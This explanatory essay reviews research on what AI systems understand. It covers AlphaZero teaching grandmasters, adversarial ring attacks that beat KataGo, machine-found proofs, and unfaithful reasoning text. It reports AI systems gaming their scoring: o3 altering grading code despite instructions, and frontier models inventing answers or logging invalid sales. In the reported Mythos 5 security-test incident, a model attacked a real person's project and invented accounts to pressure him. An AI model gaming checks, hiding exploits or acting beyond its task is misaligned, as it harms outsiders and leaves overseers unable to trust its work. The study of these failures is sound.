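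In step 3, "concept" means a direction in the internal state, which makes it an internal feature in the sense used earlier. The 2023 version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also tested the method on ideas that people already had names for. Pushing the internal state along the direction for a strategic theme could improve AlphaZero's choices in puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the directions affect play.

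The check for newness is less convincing. It compares how AlphaZero's network responds to two sets of games, so it can't rule out that someone has already had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts combine familiar principles, but argue that the combinations and the positions where they apply are new.

### Testing four grandmasters

The researchers recruited four of the world's strongest players: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved about four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

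| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one line that follows, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever", and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

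Other lessons failed. In one, about gaining space instead of winning back lost material, a grandmaster found the right move in the first round but rejected AlphaZero's move on a similar puzzle in the last round. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have priorities that AlphaZero lacks, such as getting the king to safety early. People also choose moves that will trouble a fallible opponent or end the game quickly, while AlphaZero trained against an equal, with no incentive to finish quickly.

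Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary if the study were repeated. Given this split and average, it must be at least 0.32, so 0.12 cannot be right. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

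The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, though it did have a control for the AI student, which learned less from random positions. The researchers concede that the players may have just learned to expect strange moves, but think this less likely with players this experienced. They reasonably call the study a proof of concept. It shows that top players can appreciate some of AlphaZero's ideas once they see them worked out, and probably use them in new positions, but it doesn't show that they play better chess.

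### Go programs that lose to a ring of stones

Even if experts can learn from game programs, the programs can still have something to learn from people, as in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and is far better than any professional.

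Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, the next version got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the program's own groups, then captured the ring.

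This program won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

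The attacking program plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, studied its games, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

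KataGo's developer tried to repair this by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attack stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their program further and it won 47% of games against the repaired version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **More training on ring positions.** A new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
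- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** After the last round, KataGo nearly always beat the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended version, won 81% of games at a weaker but still superhuman setting.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which does not rely on small filters. Ring attacks beat this program too.

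The rings in these attacks differ in size, position and the stones inside them. A person finds the differences minor and can easily learn to defend against all the attacks, but KataGo's training on one variant did not carry over reliably to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent who can exploit a weakness they share.

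People say that KataGo was "tricked", and the word fits, since the attacker sets a trap and KataGo plays into it. This doesn't mean that KataGo has no understanding of Go. By the standard that Queloz and Beckmann propose, it has sound circuitry for the positions that arise between strong players but not for large rings. A professional judges most positions less well than KataGo but doesn't have this gap. KataGo's strength is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who isn't trying to play well.

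### Proofs that machines found in 2026

Chess experts had to rely on AlphaZero's own evaluation of which move was best. A mathematical proof can be checked independently, because its correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. A correct proof may still be hard to follow, and people may easily follow a proof even if no person would have found it the way a machine did.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture meets the first two conditions. A quantum computer can answer some questions about a long string of bits after reading far fewer of them than an ordinary computer would need to. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, this saving cannot be exponential. The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, and its degree is low if the computer reads few of them. The conjecture is that any such low-degree polynomial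 is either nearly constant or depends noticeably on at least one bit. If so, an ordinary computer can read that bit, look for the next influential one, and continue until the answer is almost settled.

Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they withdrew the proof after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture. According to The Quantum Insider, its research system, running an Anthropic model, found the argument on the third day. The proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step. This check rules out the kind of error that ended the 2019 attempt, but it doesn't show that people can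 understand the proof. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through it and understood it.

Some results found by machines are much easier to follow than others. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture says that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from a set of polynomials, is a nonzero constant, then other polynomials can undo what the set does. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that the counterexample is a list of polynomials that any mathematician can check by hand. In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. Quanta Magazine reports that the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found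 the paper very poorly written, though a badly written paper can be rewritten. People can follow the Jacobian counterexample and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, so Fortune's (2026) description of AI as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow" is wrong about both.

Anthropic's counterexample for the invariant subspace problem, posted on 2 December 2026, is a harder case. An operator is a rule that transforms every point of a space in a linear way, as a matrix does. In an ordinary space of two or more dimensions, with complex numbers as coordinates, every matrix has a smaller subspace, such as a line through the origin, that it maps into itself. The problem asks whether the same holds for every operator on an infinite-dimensional space of a standard kind. Claude's paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. There are infinitely many subspaces to rule out, so the construction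 needs a proof that covers them all. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The proof is therefore correct, and at five pages it is short enough for specialists outside the company to work through.

Mathematicians disagree about what such results show about the models. Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, said that the Jacobian counterexample was "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect AI to be able to do, and distinguished a single counterexample from a proof. Bartosz Naskręcki told The Next Web that searching for such a counterexample takes real insight. Blumberg's distinction fits the Jacobian counterexample, which is a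 list of polynomials, but the invariant subspace result is both a counterexample and a proof.

Solving an open problem is good evidence of understanding in one respect, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had. Success on many unrelated problems is better evidence still. Aaronson (2026) noted in August that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems, in areas from quantum games to group theory. "Understood" is a reasonable word for this if it means grasping how ideas connect, since a proof consists of such connections. The evidence would be stronger if the models could also adapt their arguments to changed assumptions.

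The proofs don't show whether the models found them in a human way, because they leave out failed attempts, as mathematicians' papers do. The closest thing to evidence is people's experience of working with a model. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson on an earlier result. Aaronson recalled that GPT-5 first suggested something wrong. He told it how he knew, and after a few more rounds it gave him something better, "much like interacting with a grad student or colleague". That describes the conversation, not the model's internal method, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 shows that a model's description of its work can sound human when its method is not. Tracing the internal features behind a proof that took days to find would be far more work than tracing those behind a two-digit sum.

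## Programs that scored points by exploiting the scoring

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a model has little chance of passing without proving the theorem. Most tests are easier to exploit. Designers who want a boat to win a race or a program to run faster have to choose something a computer can measure, such as points or seconds, and a model can sometimes improve that measurement in a way they did not intend, without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

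*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines reward hacking as taking actions that score highly but that the developers or users did not intend. This definition does not depend on whether the model broke a rule or on what it knew, so reward hacking may or may not be cheating.

### Two game agents

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by finishing, and the researchers had assumed an agent trained on points would learn to race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

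Suppose all the targets on a course are worth 1,000 points in total, and a boat earns 60 points every ten seconds by circling. After three minutes the circling boat has 1,080 points and is still scoring. Training that rewards points therefore favours circling over finishing the race.

The Pinball agent that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied played an Atari version of the game better than people do. Late in its training, the relevance maps were concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches, not on the flippers that a player uses to keep the ball in play. When the researchers looked at the games those maps came from, they saw the agent nudge the table to move the ball onto a switch, run it over the switch four times to raise the score multiplier, and then rock it back and forth to score without limit. A real machine would probably have ended the turn, because it registers a tilt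 after a few strong movements. The Atari game has a tilt limit too, but the agent stayed below it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues contrast this with a network that learned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. As training went on, the relevance moved towards the corners of the wall, where the network had learned to dig tunnels, as good human players do. The researchers call this strategic behaviour. Yet both agents learned by trying actions and keeping what scored, and neither had any information that players would admire the Breakout method and object to the other.

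The CoastRunners and Pinball agents did not cheat in the ordinary sense of knowingly breaking a rule. No rule forbade circling, and the Pinball agent stayed within the one limit on nudging that the game enforced. As METR (2025) explains in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the CoastRunners agent could not have known that it was reward hacking, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. If a person played the same way, it would be good play in a contest for points, but whether it was cheating would depend on what the players had agreed.

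### What o3 did, and what it answered afterwards

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model with general knowledge. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, wrote mainly about o3. It gave the model programming and machine-learning tasks with automatic scoring, and in some runs o3 read or altered the scoring code instead of solving the problem.

The frequency of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests this is because the RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the attempt. The RE-Bench tasks may also have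 been harder, and the software that ran the model differed between the two sets.

These rates may be too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores in one set and used another language model to flag suspicious runs in the other, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, the methods found five cases in total, but both methods caught only two of them.

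To find out whether o3 recognised what it was doing, METR asked it whether a plan it had just produced followed the user's intention. For one plan, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intention, so the ten "no" answers are more informative than if it had said "no" about every task. METR also had OpenAI run a classifier over o3's chains of thought from 2,752 earlier queries. METR read the highest-scoring examples and found reasoning about the exploits that closely matched what o3 described in its output.

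METR then added one of four instructions to the prompt for a single task and ran each version 20 times. It counted a run as reward hacking if o3's first response described a plan to exploit the scoring. Telling o3 either to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still contained such a plan. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of the 20 runs contained one. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell the story was contrived. With only 20 runs, the true rate for that prompt could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, so the experiment might have missed a moderate effect of the wording.

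METR also had people take its tasks for comparison and paid them more for higher scores, which gave them a reason to cheat. It knows of only one who used the kind of exploit that the models used. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and on rare occasions METR caught them doing so. More people might have exploited the scoring code if METR had closed off those options.

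Some cases are hard to classify. On one programming task, o3 often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like behaviour learned in training, but admitted that it is not clearly "cheating". A student who searches the teacher's desk for an answer sheet that isn't there has at least tried to cheat, if he knows he shouldn't be looking. METR left another task out of its results. Models often raised their scores on it by using operations that the instructions had forbidden, but METR could not tell whether this was a learned trick or whether they had lost track of the instruction, which would not be cheating in a person.

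### Later tests, including tasks without code

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published a broader set of tests in May 2026. Most of the models in it date from 2025, among them o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The eight settings include easy and hard versions of one coding task:

| Setting | What counts as exploiting the score | What the prompt told the model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link from angry customers more than from friendly ones | Share the link at the end of a conversation |
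| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing | A loose check will look for an answer to every task |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota | Record confirmed sales |
| Coding (two settings) | Passing a test whose expected answer is wrong | The model may withdraw if it notices a mistake |
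| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that will score highly | Which answer the grader favours |
| Multiple choice, reward for misconduct | Choosing a bad action that earns a high reward | Which action earns the reward |

Every frontier model exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

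These cases differ in how close they come to cheating. A salesperson who logs a colleague's sale as their own breaks a rule that everyone in the office knows. But if a teacher announces which wrong answer will get the most marks, a pupil may reasonably take that as a request for it. The customer-service and email scores are also biased upwards, because each is a difference between two rates and the researchers replaced negative differences with zero. A model that treated both kinds of customer alike would still score a little above zero on average, because chance differences count in only one direction.

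The researchers tried two ways of reducing the exploits. The first was to give the models a legitimate way out of an impossible task. In data entry, telling them to skip anything they couldn't solve cut invented answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The models therefore seem to have invented many of the answers because they had no approved alternative, which is closer to bluffing than to defying a rule. The second way was to forbid the particular exploit, which reduced the sales violations almost to zero but made much less difference in the coding tasks. METR had also found that instructions barely helped on a coding task, which suggests that code is a special case.

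### The security test that reached a real person

The most serious recent case arose from a July 2026 test of computer-security skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards for cybersecurity were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

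During that run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character who belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explains the attack. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary that the model writes. The original summary had already called real people simulated. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones and proceeded as follows:

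1. Take the summary from just before the model submitted the code.
2. Add between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer is a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet access is real.
3. Let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could come to harm.
4. Separately, give a model the same summary and ask it directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it is within the scope of the test.

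With about four added statements about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs that had 16 statements. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Those three runs are still alarming, although the order may have carried less weight because it was in the model's own summary rather than coming from the user, as it normally would.

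Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued after judging, when asked, that the attack would hurt someone. The size of this mismatch between judgment and action depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it treated the evidence in a way that favoured the conclusion that suited its task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every bad argument the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer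 was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable, whereas random mistakes should favour both views. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security tasks to see how common the behaviour is. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning text.

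| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
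| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might not stop if the attack were easier. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly judged the attack wrong, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, and they may behave differently when they don't suspect it. GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain because in 89% of its runs the model concluded, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. Even so, the attack was outside its assigned task.

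### Did the language models cheat?

We may be able to explain all this without supposing that a model wants to cheat. If exploits sometimes earned high rewards, training made similar behaviour more likely. Other training taught the model to answer questions about right and wrong as a conscientious person would. A model that learned these things separately could carry out a plan and condemn it a moment later, just as Claude added two numbers by one method and described another. On this view, o3's ten answers of "no" show that it could judge a plan when asked, but not that it was judging the plan while making it.

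There is good evidence that training plays a part. METR did not reward o3 for its score in the tests, so the tendency must have come from earlier. The search for answers that didn't exist also looks like a habit carried over from tasks that had them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with later versions that had received additional reinforcement learning on reasoning. The later version exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings, where much of the training took place, and 43% elsewhere. They also cite Anthropic's view that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code tailored to particular tests partly because training had rewarded it.

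Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine whether the training had reinforced particular exploits or a general way of reasoning that happens to find them. Some of the increase may also come from greater ability, since the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 showed in a similar incident.

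The behavior in the transcripts also looks less automatic than the word "habit" implies. The o3 model worked out a different exploit for each task and described its purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found slightly more exploits when they raised the models' reasoning effort from low to high, whereas reflexive exploits should become rarer with more time to reason. However, two Claude models exploited the scoring at least as often with no reasoning as with it.

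A model that acts out of habit can still be cheating. Somebody who has marked cards for years does it out of habit, but he is still cheating because he knows the rule while he breaks it. Habit is therefore a reason to avoid the word "cheated" only if the model's knowledge of the rule plays no part when it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues have some evidence on this from the models' reasoning text during the attacks. Possible harm to real people or systems came up in this text in 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model. In those runs the issue came up before or during the act, not just in reply to a question. In the others, the text does not show whether the model took the harm into account.

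For o3, "cheating" fits best in the runs where METR's prompt told it not to cheat and it still planned to exploit the scoring for a higher score. The evidence is weakest on whether o3 knew it was breaking the rule. METR reports o3's judgement of one plan and the effect of the instructions on one task, but doesn't show that o3 recognised the breach in those runs. Since o3 could judge such plans correctly, and it discussed exploits openly in its reasoning text, I would not call this a mere malfunction, as one could the boat's behaviour.

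"Cheated" is a fair description of those runs, but not of the runs where no instruction ruled out the exploit and o3 took its actions to be what the user wanted.

Whether Mythos 5 cheated depends on the run. If it believed in the original test that the maintainer was a simulated character, it was wrong and had poor reasons for the belief, but it may not have known it was breaking a rule. The breach is clearer in the three replays where it read an order not to attack and continued. Even there, "cheated" describes only the attempt to win the exercise by forbidden means. A person who sent malicious code to a stranger and invented accounts to pressure him would be accused of something more serious than cheating.

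The word "cheat" can also mislead about remedies. People usually respond to human cheating by stating the rule and punishing breaches. Stating the rule worked for the sales task and mostly worked for Mythos 5, but it hardly worked for o3's coding task. On punishment, METR cites work at OpenAI in which models penalised for exploits during training sometimes switched to ones that were harder to detect. METR suggests using each detected exploit to fix the scoring instead, which removes the reward for that exploit without teaching the model to hide it.

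## Whether a model's written explanation describes what it did

Claude wrote that it had carried the 1 when its internal features showed no carrying, and o3 condemned plans it had just produced. Training makes a model's text likely, or makes it lead to a high score, and neither requires the text to report accurately how the model reached its answer, though readers naturally take it as such a report. An explanation can therefore be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the answer.

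### Planting a hint

The standard test introduces a cause that the researchers know about and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one option, such as "the answer is C".
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning text for those questions and count how often it mentions the hint.

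If a model switches to the hinted option on 50 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them, its disclosure rate is 20%. On the other 40, the reasons it wrote for choosing that option must be incomplete, because it chose a different option when there was no hint. A few of the switches may be due to chance, since models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

In an early test from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and when the pattern led the models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

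In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Chua and Evans ran a similar test that year, comparing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. The table gives the rates Barez and colleagues report for both tests.

| Test | Model | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
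| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | about 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |

Training in reasoning seems to help, but R1's two scores are 20 points apart, so the rate depends heavily on the hints and on what counts as a mention. Šekrst gives a different figure for Chen and colleagues' result, with disclosure in well under 20% of cases, which may describe the individual hints rather than the average. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates do not apply to current ones.

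Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A model may leave out the hint but describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. The tests can also understate unfaithfulness, because a model that mentions the hint may still have invented the other steps.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked on a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model's written derivation went from a cosine of 0.8 to the answer 4, but an attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4, choosing 0.8 because that value would produce it.

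### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation and illustrate them with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm, which makes the longest side 13 cm and the perimeter 30 cm.

- **Causal relevance.** Each step affects the conclusion. If researchers can replace a step with its opposite and the model gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
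- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion comes from the written reasoning. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question and the model copies 32 without mentioning it, the answer depends on that line and not on the steps.
- **Completeness.** The explanation includes every critical cause, though not every calculation inside the network.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

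Models break these conditions in several ways. In work by Arcuschin and colleagues, some models made a mistake in one step and used the correct value later without noting the mistake. In the triangle problem, a model would calculate the longest side as 16 and then add 13. A reader who followed the written steps would not get the model's answer.

The fourth condition, soundness, does not belong with the others. Barez and colleagues call the four jointly necessary, but they also concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. They are right to concede this, since a faithful account of a mistaken derivation has to include the mistake.

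It is also hard to test whether a model used a written step, because neither a changed nor an unchanged answer is conclusive on its own. When Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. The step may have played no part in the answer, or the model may have used it but had another way to reach 12, such as a memorised fact. If an edit does change the answer, the edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that it disrupts the calculation.

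### When the written steps do the work

A language model receives its own earlier words as input when it produces the next one, so a written intermediate result can carry information that the network needs later. On a hard enough problem, the text is therefore part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. Claude can add two-digit numbers in a single pass without written steps, so any steps it does write may not reflect what it did. But the model may be unable to finish a long derivation without writing out the steps.

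Two studies that Šekrst describes support this reading. Tutek and colleagues removed the information in particular reasoning steps from a model's weights, measured how its answers changed, and found that the answers depended on only some of the steps. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that only narrow stretches of the text influence the answer, and that this influence is greater on problems that need more computation and in models trained for reasoning. Large models without that training often answered without using what they had written.

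But a model can benefit from writing without using what the words mean. Pfau and colleagues found that models could solve some problems they had failed if they first wrote meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, because each extra word gives the network another round of calculation. Other work found that models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. So if a model is more accurate when it writes out its steps, that does not show that it followed them. Removing or changing individual steps gives better evidence, though this method has problems.

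### Turning an internal state into English

If a model's account of itself is unreliable, researchers can try to produce a description from its internal state instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this for several Claude models. An autoencoder is a program that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the code is a passage of English. The program has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an internal state into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an internal state. Each training step works as follows:

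1. Run some text through the original model and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at one word and one layer.
2. Give this state to the verbalizer, which writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give the description alone to the reconstructor, which produces its own list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared distance between the two lists.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

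The score compares this distance with what the reconstructor would get by ignoring the description and always giving the average state:

score = 1 − (average squared distance from the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance from the average state)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. If the average is at distance 10 from the original and the reconstruction is at distance 3, the score is 0.7, so the description was enough to recover 70% of the variation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

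This reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

To test whether the descriptions are related to what the model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's internal state at the line break. When this change was large enough,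 the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, or be spread over several words. Pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" even if it had no plan.

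Another experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's state, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word specifies which number to write. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public service.

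### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that the score measures the wrong thing. To rebuild an internal state, the reconstructor needs only a description that distinguishes it from other states, not a true account of what the state does. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then explains that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. If the list is enough to identify the state, the explanation could be false or missing with little effect on the score. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps to explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin.

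Evidence from a small model suggests the problem is at least as bad as they claim. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes training two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the second from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68. Yet 92.4% of the first autoencoder's claims about the text the model was reading were false, as were 99.3% of the second's.

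The false descriptions probably worked because they still contained useful information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything else up. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of the summaries, which deals with that last word, scored 0.67. Training does remove material that doesn't help the reconstructor. When the experimenters added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within the first eighth of training.

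Claude's own autoencoder does better. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about the theme of a text are right, but only 28% of its claims about particular names and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims are often close to the truth, such as the wrong source on Korean history for a text that is about Korean history. They therefore look for themes that recur over several words and check them in other ways. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English question. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

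Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text" but warns that the resulting descriptions can be wrong. Šekrst and Geld think readers will remember the slogan, and they argue that independent checks are missing where people most want them. On 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude took the task for a test, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to lower the figure. This shows that something in the model responds to the difference between tests and real use, but it could be a reaction to artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested.

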